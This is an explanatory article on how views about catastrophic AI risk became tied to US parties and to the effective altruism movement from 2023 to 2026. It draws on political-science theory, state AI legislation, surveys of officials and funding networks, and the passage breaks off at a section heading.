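# How AI risk positions became tied to parties and communities among policymakers

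## What it means for positions on AI risk to sort

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised versions of this worry decades before any political party had a view on it. Between 2023 and 2026, the worry became associated in the United States with the philanthropic movement effective altruism, with the label "doomer", and increasingly with one side of party politics. Political scientists call this kind of process sorting.

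Loss of control is the most debated possibility. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

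Estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals' estimates, from under 0.01% for the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists are rough, because people mean different things by "doom" and sources can differ on the same person's estimate. This one puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%.

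Fixing the definition of a catastrophe narrows the spread in risk estimates but doesn't remove it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. So two people can differ fivefold about the danger because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, which isn't obviously a Democratic or Republican question.

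### Sorting, polarization and dislike

Positions on an issue sort when they increasingly match people's party or community, whether or not average opinion changes. For example, a legislature might have 100 members, split evenly between two parties, with 50 members worried about AI. At first, each party has 25 of the worried members. Some years later, 40 of them are in Party A and 10 are in Party B.

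| | Worried in Party A | Worried in Party B | Worried overall | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
| Later | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 100 | 60 points |

Average concern has not changed, but the party gap has grown from 0 to 60 points. Someone guessing each member's view from party alone would once have got 50 out of 100 right and would now get 80.

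The amount of disagreement hasn't changed either. The 100 members form 4,950 possible pairs, and in both years 2,500 of them hold opposite views. At first, 1,250 of the disagreeing pairs are members of the same party. Later, only 800 are, and the other 1,700 are members of different parties. The first legislature shows ordinary disagreement, because its members are as divided as they could be but knowing a member's party doesn't help predict their view.

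Average opinion can also shift during sorting. If 45 of Party A's 50 members and 20 of Party B's 50 end up worried, the total number worried has risen from 50 to 65, and the parties are 50 percentage points apart. Headlines about growing concern and a growing party divide would both be accurate.

Polarization is the movement of positions towards opposite extremes, and it can happen with or without sorting. Suppose each worried member puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and every other member puts it at 10%. If the two groups move to 40% and 0% while the parties stay evenly mixed, opinion has polarized, but both parties still average 20%. Pure sorting can happen without anyone changing their estimate. With 40 of the worried members in Party A and 10 in Party B, the party averages become 26% and 14%. The gap between the parties is then 12 points, compared with 60 points when the same hundred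 people answer the yes-or-no question. Party gaps from different polls are therefore hard to compare without knowing how the questions were worded.

Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks that Americans at large have mostly sorted and not polarized. He writes in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* that "the middle still exists, but it is not welcome in either party". Levendusky (2009) similarly concludes in *The Partisan Sort* that as leaders in Washington moved apart from the 1970s on, most voters responded by matching their party to their ideology, and only a small minority became more extreme.

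The first row of the table could turn into the second in three ways. Fifteen members of Party A might start worrying while fifteen in Party B stop, fifteen worried members of Party B might switch parties with fifteen relaxed members of Party A, or elections might replace members whose views don't match their party's. Fiorina reports that sorting in Congress has come mostly from replacement, since individual members seldom change how they vote. But replacement takes many elections, and the period from 2023 to 2026 contains only two federal ones. If positions on AI sorted quickly, it is more likely that members changed their minds, and most likely that they took a position for the first time on an issue they had never had to consider.

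Dislike between parties is separate from sorting. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, treats party membership as a social identity, more like supporting a sports team than choosing an investment. She distinguishes how extreme people's positions are from what she calls social polarization, meaning bias towards one's own side, activism on its behalf, and anger at the other. Using American election surveys from 1972 to 2004, she argues that when party and ideology line up, social polarization grows much more than the extremity of positions does. Sorting can therefore increase dislike, but the gap between parties' positions on AI doesn't show how much they dislike each other.

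### Belief, policy and label

"Worried about AI" covers a person's belief about the risk, the policy they prefer, and their willingness to be associated with a label, and each of these can sort independently of the others.

A senator may think an AI catastrophe is quite possible and still oppose a state safety law because she wants a single federal rule or fears that a slowdown would give China the lead. Her colleague may not believe in the risk of catastrophe at all, yet vote for the same law because it would also expose fraud or protect whistleblowers. A third member may share the first senator's belief and support the law, but refuse to appear publicly with anyone the newspapers call a doomer.

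The distinction matters for measurement. In the example of the hundred legislators, suppose each party still has 25 worried members, and Party A's leaders back a safety bill that Party B's leaders oppose. Out of loyalty, fifteen unworried members of Party A vote yes and fifteen worried members of Party B vote no. Party A then votes 40 to 10 for the bill and Party B votes 40 to 10 against it, so the parties differ by 60 percentage points on policy but not at all on belief.

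The labels people adopt can likewise differ from their positions. Mason draws on survey research by Malka and Lelkes, which found that people's identity as liberals or conservatives is separable from their views on issues. She also cites Ellis and Stimson, who distinguish Americans' "operational" ideology, the policies they favour, from their "symbolic" ideology, the label they give themselves. Labels in the AI debate may not match people's opinions about AI any more closely.

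A source label is a name for the group behind a claim, and people use it to judge the claim. Three such labels keep coming up.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and funding network that seeks to do the most good per dollar and has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. Its backers call it an "intellectual project", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, while critics say its preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Many members call themselves effective altruists. Opponents also apply the label to researchers, campaigners and officials who have taken money from EA funders or merely share the movement's concern about AI risk, and some of those people reject it.

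"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. Its most frequent users are people who want fewer restrictions on AI, who sometimes apply it to anyone who favours safety regulation, though a few people called doomers have adopted the word as a joke. A related term, "p(doom)", is wry shorthand for a person's "probability of doom". No particular p(doom) makes someone a doomer. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose estimate was 10% assuming rapid progress, could be called a doomer by some speakers and not by others.

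An accelerationist wants AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Some engineers and investors call themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, a name they coined as a play on effective altruism. Safety advocates use "accelerationist" as a criticism, and also apply it to executives and officials who have never called themselves that.

### How a party comes to own a position

Most policy questions never become party questions. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, describe how some do. Leaders divide over the issue first, then voters notice that the parties differ and come to like or dislike them for it. Party membership and opinion on the issue line up among the public only then.

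Racial desegregation is an example of an issue on which positions sorted by party. In the roll-call votes of 1945, Republicans were the more liberal party on race, and by 1980 Democrats were. The congressional parties began to move after the 1958 elections, but public perceptions shifted only around 1964. In 1960, when voters were asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference.

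In this account, leaders give followers a party cue, a signal about which position belongs to the party's members. Cues vary in clarity, and *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (Levendusky 2010) gives the example of abortion. In the early 1970s both parties had large groups on each side, and a voter looking for "the Democratic position" would have struggled to find one. By the late 1990s the parties stood far apart and most members within each agreed, so the cue was easy to follow. Levendusky also produced this effect in an experiment. By the same standard, a near-unanimous party vote on AI is a much stronger cue than a single senator's speech. Without such cues, opinion need not follow party at all. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues) finds different patterns of opinion change on questions where party cues are absent.

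Issue ownership is related to sorting but distinct from it. In John Petrocik's theory, which he applied to the 1980 election in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996), a party owns an issue when voters think it handles that issue better, and its candidates therefore talk about it more. A party can own an issue even when its rival wants the same thing. In their chapter *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, Green and Jennings find that parties' reputations for handling issues change frequently in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany, and that ownership sometimes passes from one party to its rival.

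Some scholars question the view that sorting starts with party leaders. *The Roots of Polarization* accepts that the parties' split on race drove the realignment, but adds that racial attitudes already went together with other cultural attitudes among the public well before the parties emphasised them, so each party took in an existing set of views. If that is right, cues from party leaders would only partly explain how positions on AI sort, and it would also matter which other opinions people worried about AI already hold. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman similarly argue that the partisans who have polarized did so across whole programmes rather than issue by issue. A new question like AI risk could then sort simply because politicians treat it as part of an old one, such as government regulation of business.

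### Why policymakers are not like voters

Most of this research is about the public, and policymakers work under different pressures. Fiorina's evidence indicates that the political class sorts earlier and further than the public does. On abortion, the average Democrat in the electorate favoured legality in about 4.5 of six listed circumstances, and the average Republican in about 3.5. Going by the 2012 party platforms, most Democratic convention delegates would have said six and most Republican delegates zero. The gap also grew with political involvement that year, as weak partisans of the two parties were 20 points apart on whether abortion should always be a woman's choice, strong partisans were 40 points apart, and donors and campaign workers were further apart still.

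Legislators hear from donors and activists far more than from weak partisans. Primaries give committed partisans more influence still, because they are most of the voters who turn out. Researchers have struggled to show that primaries by themselves make politicians more extreme, but even a moderate legislator may avoid a position that could lose them the nomination.

In principle, staff make politicians less dependent on party cues. A voter with little time may have little else to go on, whereas a senator can have someone read the bill and call experts. But politicians are also unusually good at reading cues. In *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* (Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue, 2023), state legislators and members of the public used profiles in which party was the only useful clue to judge how members of Congress had voted. The legislators did much better than even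 the most attentive members of the public, although irrelevant details somewhat misled them too. Politicians will therefore probably notice that a position on AI has become tied to a party long before their constituents do.

Policymakers also leave a voting record. Carmines and Stimson relied on roll calls because they are frequent, public and easy to count, and opponents and donors like them for the same reasons. A voter can change their view of AI without anyone noticing, but a legislator who does so has to explain an old vote. Legislators therefore have a good reason to find out where their party stands before they first vote on the issue.

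## Why early AI legislation had no fixed party sides

American state legislatures considered about 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022, and 19 became law. Most of the 19 set up study commissions, encouraged innovation or built up government expertise. Six regulated how people could use AI. Neither party had a settled position on AI, so legislators who split by party over one of these laws could agree on the next.

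Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of state legislators with a close study of five of the six regulatory laws, which they grouped into four cases. They left out the sixth, an Alabama law on facial recognition, because its records were hard to get and it resembled one of the others. None of the laws concerns catastrophic AI risk, but they show how legislators behave on AI before their parties have signaled a position.

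### What state legislators believed and wanted

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The offices replied before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI to wide public attention.

Most of the legislators were worried about AI. Sixty-five percent preferred to start regulating it now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% agreed that it needs careful management. The parties differed more on who should manage it and on some uses of AI.

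| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
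| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if it were random, a gap between the parties would have to be roughly 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gaps on formal regulation, police use and autonomous weapons are well above that. A survey of this size could miss a real difference of ten points, so the smaller gaps don't prove that the parties agreed.

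Most Republicans who didn't want formal regulation still wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives, and only 8% of all Republicans thought companies should regulate themselves. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's expertise in AI. So legislators of both parties said they were concerned about AI, but they disagreed about how much the government should do about it.

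Jacobson and colleagues also examined which answers tended to go together among the 91 legislators who answered all twelve relevant questions. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to support for ethics and regulation. Party had little to do with where legislators fell on this range, though it was related to a second pattern, which accounted for 21%. These legislators disagreed a good deal but had not yet sorted by party.

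### Problem definition

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers", features of a proposal that can lead legislators to divide by party. One is how a bill's supporters define the problem. Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessment is their main example.

Courts use risk-assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear or commit a new crime. In its original form, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned these tools until tests showed them to be "free of bias". A tool would have passed if it predicted equally well for people inside and outside groups protected by discrimination law, and its errors were balanced between them.

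At the committee hearing, supporters of the bill said the tools could bring racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that the bias they described did not exist. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys opposed the bill for different reasons. He said that existing bail rules were unfair to people without money, that bias in algorithms was only a theoretical worry by comparison, and that the bill would hinder bail reform.

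The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, changed the argument, saying that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to any factor and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". He then moved the *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the whole text. The version that became law, *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), contains no bias test. It opens the data and records behind each tool to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and stops builders from using trade secrecy to withhold the material in court. According to the Idaho Legislature, the House passed the amended bill 66–2, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate amended it again and passed it 33–0, and the final House vote was 60–0.

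The original version of Idaho's House Bill 118, on pretrial risk-assessment algorithms, attracted support for different reasons. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, backed it because risk-assessment tools "maintain racial bias" (*2019 -- HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm*, 2019). Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated it favourably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, because it would increase public access to government information.

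Idaho fits the claim that transparency unites legislators where racial fairness divides them. But the amendment removed a ban as well as an argument about race, and some members may have supported the bill because it now required less. If so, the new definition of the problem would explain only part of the increase in support.

### Policy tool

The policy tool is what a law makes people do. Illinois shows this trigger most clearly because its legislature dealt with the same technology twice and asked for more the second time.

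A 2019 Illinois law covered employers that use AI to analyse video interviews. It required them to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get written consent, according to the *Roll Call* page of LegiScan, a bill-tracking service. Representative Williams, a Democratic supporter, presented notification as an uncontroversial rule that could apply to any technology. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, checked that this was all the bill did and called it a good "personal protection bill". The Chamber of Commerce registered its support, and the bill passed with votes from both parties.

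Two years later, an amendment proposed requiring employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide who got an in-person interview. The state would check the data for signs of racial bias. The amendment had no enforcement provisions. Wheeler, a Republican representative, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but some opponents thought even reporting was too great a burden for small businesses. Some Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

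Jacobson and colleagues call this an emerging partisan divide, but it was small. LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021) records a House vote of 112–5, on a calendar for bills that leaders expect to pass with little opposition, and a Senate vote of 43–11. Since 2019, the definition of the problem had changed as well as the tool. The Illinois Senate Democrats' press release *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes advances* presented the amendment as a measure against discrimination, the problem definition that had caused trouble in Idaho.

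The researchers call agreement on a mild measure "pseudo-consensus" when it hides disagreement about what should follow. A Democrat might vote for a notification rule as a first step towards stricter regulation, while a Republican might vote for it because it is cheap, makes stricter regulation less likely, and implies that the state accepts AI in hiring. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned in 2019 that notification might do nothing about discrimination while helping employers justify using the software. A unanimous vote on a mild AI law is therefore weak evidence that the parties agree about AI.

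### Stakeholders

Legislators also respond to who supports and opposes a bill. When asked which groups to listen to on AI, Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. But both parties ranked academics second, on average, as a source of advice on AI's ethical and social effects, and third on security and economic competition.

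Colorado passed two AI laws in consecutive years, and very different groups testified on each. The 2021 law bars insurers from unfair discrimination, including through algorithms and outside consumer data. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it, and no academic testified. The vote followed party lines. LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021) lists 25 sponsors, all Democrats, and final votes of 19–13 in the Senate and 41–23 in the House.

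Colorado's Democrats and Republicans could still agree on legislation that year. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2021) shows that the Senate passed a general data privacy bill 35–0 in the same session, with 21 Democrats and 14 Republicans in favour.

The 2022 law paused purchases of facial-recognition systems by police and public schools, set interim rules for their use and created a working group to propose permanent ones. It was stricter than the insurance law, yet it won some Republican votes, including those of members who had spoken against the insurance bill. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. The only witnesses against it came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a young company that sells facial recognition and had little experience of lobbying. Police use the technology and would have been Clearview's natural allies, but they were divided, and a representative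 of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause until there were clear rules.

Business doesn't always oppose regulation either. Idaho's bill had a powerful supporter in the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. Risk-assessment tools threaten their business, because courts that trust the tools can release more people without bail. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Republican legislators who listen to business could then support regulation without opposing business. Jacobson and colleagues expect such opportunities to become rarer as AI developers learn to lobby in every state.

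### Policy area

The remaining trigger is a bill's policy area. Political scientists call such an area a policy subsystem, meaning the committees, interest groups, experts and habits of argument that have built up around a subject like insurance or policing. AI had no subsystem of its own in 2019, so a bill about it could fall under several existing ones, and it tended to take on the party divisions of the one it fell under. Legislators' opinions in the table above show the same pattern, with the widest party gaps on police and weapons, where the parties already disagreed.

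In the paper, "subsystem shopping" means choosing, among these areas, the one where a proposal will meet the least resistance. It differs from the older idea of venue shopping, in which campaigners choose an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. A subsystem shopper can stay in the same legislature and change what the bill is about.

In Idaho, supporters moved the debate from criminal justice towards the government's use of AI in general. A witness from the ACLU described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed regulating risk assessment. In Colorado, the facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it partly an education bill.

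It is hard to know how much of this was strategy, since a sponsor may have included schools because schools were buying the technology. The comparison between Colorado's two laws is also weak because they differ on all four triggers. The insurance bill was about discrimination, regulated private companies, united an industry against it and fell in an area where the parties had long disagreed, while the facial-recognition bill raised several problems, restricted public bodies, faced weak opposition and crossed two areas. Any of these differences could explain why only the facial-recognition bill won Republican votes, so the cases make the triggers plausible but don't show which matters most.

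### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

In a larger survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a separate sample of 504 a year later. The Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruism movement, funded the data collection.

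Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. The study's statistical model did not confirm that the Republican rise was larger than the Democratic one. The two samples also contained different people, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Still, there is no sign that the surge of attention to AI in 2023 immediately widened the gap between the parties.

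The survey also asked about 17 possible effects of AI and 15 policies. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Hatz and colleagues found a significant party difference on only two of the effects, physical health and quality of life, with Republicans more pessimistic about both. The parties differed significantly on 13 of the policies, and Democrats favoured all 13 more than Republicans did. They did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules or a ban on police use of facial recognition, the subjects on which Colorado's legislators had crossed party lines.

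On a five-point scale of agreement, Democrats and Republicans were about 1.7 points apart on a universal basic income and about 0.6 apart on rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The parties had disagreed about many of the policies, such as higher corporate taxes, long before AI was given as a reason for them. They had no such history of disagreement over AI safety rules, yet they differed on these too, while expecting much the same harm from AI. If beliefs about danger had driven policy preferences, Republicans should have supported regulation at least as much as Democrats did.

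### What the four triggers predict for catastrophic risk

Neither survey included a question about extinction or loss of control. The closest question in the state survey was about autonomous weapons, and the parties were 36 points apart on it. The closest in the local survey was whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely. Of the officials who answered, 56% thought it would, with almost no difference between the parties. The questions aren't equivalent, because legislators had to weigh a danger against a military advantage, while local officials only had to make a forecast. Together, the results suggest that a catastrophic outcome need not divide the parties until someone connects it to a decision about defence.

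The case studies include only bills that became law, not those that party conflict killed, so early AI politics may look more cooperative than it was. The survey also received no replies from California or Texas. California's absence matters more, because its 2024 bill SB 1047 was the first big legislative fight over catastrophic AI risk.

With those reservations, the four triggers yield predictions that later events can test. Loss of control is a new, technical problem that neither party owned, like Idaho's black box. Legislators from both parties should therefore be able to worry about it until supporters or opponents connect it to an issue a party does own, such as racial fairness or the size of government.

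The choice of policy tool will probably matter more in legislation on catastrophic AI risk than it did in legislation on hiring software. Rules that make developers publish safety plans or report accidents are likely to win votes from both parties, while licences, legal liability and new agencies are likely to lose Republican votes. Anyone who takes the danger seriously is unlikely to be satisfied with disclosure for long, so agreement on mild measures could be another pseudo-consensus.

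Both parties will probably listen to academics who warn of catastrophe, provided legislators still see them as independent experts and not as members of a movement. Business support will be harder to find than it was in Idaho. Bail insurers feared a specific loss and had an association to lobby for them, whereas a catastrophe would hurt every industry, so no industry has a special reason to pay for lobbyists. If AI developers disagree with one another, Republicans will probably split, as they did over facial recognition in Colorado. If developers unite against a bill, most Republicans will probably oppose it.

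The policy area is the hardest of the four to predict from. Treating catastrophic risk as consumer protection should produce votes like the one on Colorado's insurance law. Treating it as national security could attract Republicans to measures against foreign AI but make them less receptive to limits on American systems. Governments can also move the subject to another policy area. Jacobson and colleagues see a sign of such a shift in the American statements at the 2025 Paris summit, which favoured opportunity over safety.

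The political scientist Saunders expects less room for choice. In *AIPolitics 19*, he predicts that "AI will sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did", by activating existing divisions. If he is right, subsystem shopping can delay a party split over AI but is unlikely to prevent one.

If a bill's requirements and framing trigger party divisions, the parties should divide over binding rules before they divide over how likely a catastrophe is, and the same legislator should vote differently on different AI bills. Making a bill less strict or framing it differently should also win back some lost votes. The theory of party cues instead predicts that a clear signal from a president or party leader will move members on many AI bills at once, whatever those bills require. The state laws of 2019 to 2022 can't show which effect is stronger, because no national leader had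 yet given legislators a signal.

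## How concern about catastrophe became identified with effective altruism

While state legislatures were passing their first AI laws, the people working on catastrophic AI risk were mostly outside politics, in a small community of researchers and donors. Their concern predated effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, about a decade before the movement took its name. Effective altruists contributed money, which paid for research posts, then think tanks, and eventually staff in Washington.

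### Grants, think tanks and fellowships

The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the government on AI and national security.

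Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials concentrated too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make arms races more dangerous. The page also lists ways the grant might go wrong, including that CSET could draw regulators' attention to AI too early. Open Philanthropy thought heavy government involvement "could be premature and might be harmful at this time".

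CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy valued his standing with officials and believed that he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. His founding team included Helen Toner, the director of strategy, who came from Open Philanthropy, but also the CIA's former lead analyst of Chinese technology and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. After further grants, CSET announced that its main funder's total support had passed $100 million.

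Open Philanthropy also publicly invited applications for fully funded placements in Congress, executive agencies and think tanks, starting in 2022. It spent $2,869,940 on that year's group and published the name and host of all fifteen fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and three joined executive agencies dealing with defence, health and cybersecurity. The other two went to Congress, one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and one to a Senate commerce subcommittee.

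The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks before they and host offices choose each other. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, far less than technology companies pay. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

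Matheny had moved from CSET to the Biden White House and then become president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s. In June 2023 he testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2023), chaired by Frank Lucas, a Republican. Neither party was avoiding the network's experts. An office that accepted a fellow got free technical help and probably had little reason to think of this as dealing with a movement.

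### The collapse of FTX

Before November 2022, most people who had heard of effective altruism knew it for advising people to give to charities that prevent malaria. That month, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor. His FTX Future Fund supported research meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and according to the American Bankruptcy Institute it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. The New York Times later counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to AI organisations. About $500 million of this was a single investment in the AI company Anthropic, so the total is a poor measure of funding for independent safety research.

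The Future Fund's team resigned on the day of the bankruptcy. In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, Kahn (2022) explained to business readers that Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to research on preventing a future AI from destroying humanity. Gamboa (2022) reported for the Associated Press that some commentators blamed effective altruism's way of thinking for his conduct. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and had advised the fund, rejected that charge, according to Fortune (2022). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

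The collapse therefore left concern about AI associated with a disgraced patron. It also involved party politics, because Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest donors to Democrats in the 2022 elections, though he later said he had secretly given as much to Republicans. Members of Congress treated FTX as a cryptocurrency issue at the time, and the connection to AI policy came later. The conservative magazine The Federalist (2024) attacked the Biden administration's AI appointments in an article that introduced effective altruism as "the movement popularized by Sam Bankman-Fried".

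Bankman-Fried's fraud is some evidence about the movement's judgement of people, which matters to an official deciding whether to rely on its advice, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### The quarrel over present harms

Critics on the left had their own reasons to distrust the same people, and these became prominent in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the angriest replies came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry, but who said the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing.

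Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the complaints on each side. Researchers of present harms, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, accused those worried about catastrophe of inventing probabilities without evidence and of believing the industry's hype. They argued that a community made up largely of well-off white men from elite universities cared about extinction because it was the one AI harm likely to reach them. Some traced the concern to an ideology with roots in eugenics. They also complained that catastrophe researchers seemed better at attracting funds, students and sympathetic officials.

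Catastrophe researchers replied that their critics were offering insults instead of arguments. They said that AI was improving unpredictably and that nobody knew how to ensure its goals would be compatible with human ones. Working only on present harms could therefore prove futile if a catastrophe followed. They also thought it unfair to judge the case for preventing a catastrophe by its proponents' other beliefs.

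Besides the insults, Bristow and colleagues found a substantive disagreement about whether anyone will build autonomous systems that people can't control. Catastrophe researchers expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while researchers of present harms think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two communities also differ in their values. The first tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Yet both distrust companies' promises, want stronger regulation, and support many of the same proposals.

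The paper warns that sorting would waste this common ground. A sorted debate loses its "surprising validators", people who are believable because their own side usually says the opposite. Examples include a civil rights researcher who takes loss of control seriously and an effective altruist who works on biased hiring software.

The quarrel soon reached senior politicians. In a London speech during the week of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that harms AI was already causing also feel existential to their victims. She gave the example of an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Harris did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, but her speech made her a prominent Democratic advocate for the position of the present-harm researchers.

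The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has argued that concern about extinction often overshadowed material harms in the policy fights of 2023 and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argued that think tanks tied to the movement had used their access to the Biden White House to promote an arms race. Yet CSET was founded partly out of fear of such a race. Jacobin could still be right about the effect, because a think tank that studies Chinese AI for security officials may strengthen the rivalry its funder hoped to moderate.

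### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Philosophers, economists, legal scholars and pandemic scientists also signed.

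The Center for AI Safety wanted its *Statement on AI Risk* to make concern about catastrophe easier to admit. One purpose the statement gives is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. This was valuable to politicians because they could raise the subject by citing Hinton, whose reputation did not come from effective altruism.

But the statement couldn't fully separate the concern from the movement, because Open Philanthropy had funded the organisation that published it. The signatures of company executives gave sceptics another reason for suspicion, since a firm that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising it, and large developers can afford regulation that would ruin smaller competitors. The statement gave no probability and proposed no law, so two people could sign it even if one thought the danger ten times as likely as the other did. It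 is good evidence that eminent scientists wanted governments to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't show much agreement about anything more specific.

British ministers were the first to take up the scientists' warning. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced a global AI summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). By October he was himself warning of catastrophic risks. By then, journalists were asking which movement had persuaded him, and Politico had published a report by Laurie Clarke under a headline about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping his AI plans.

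### Politico's reports from Washington

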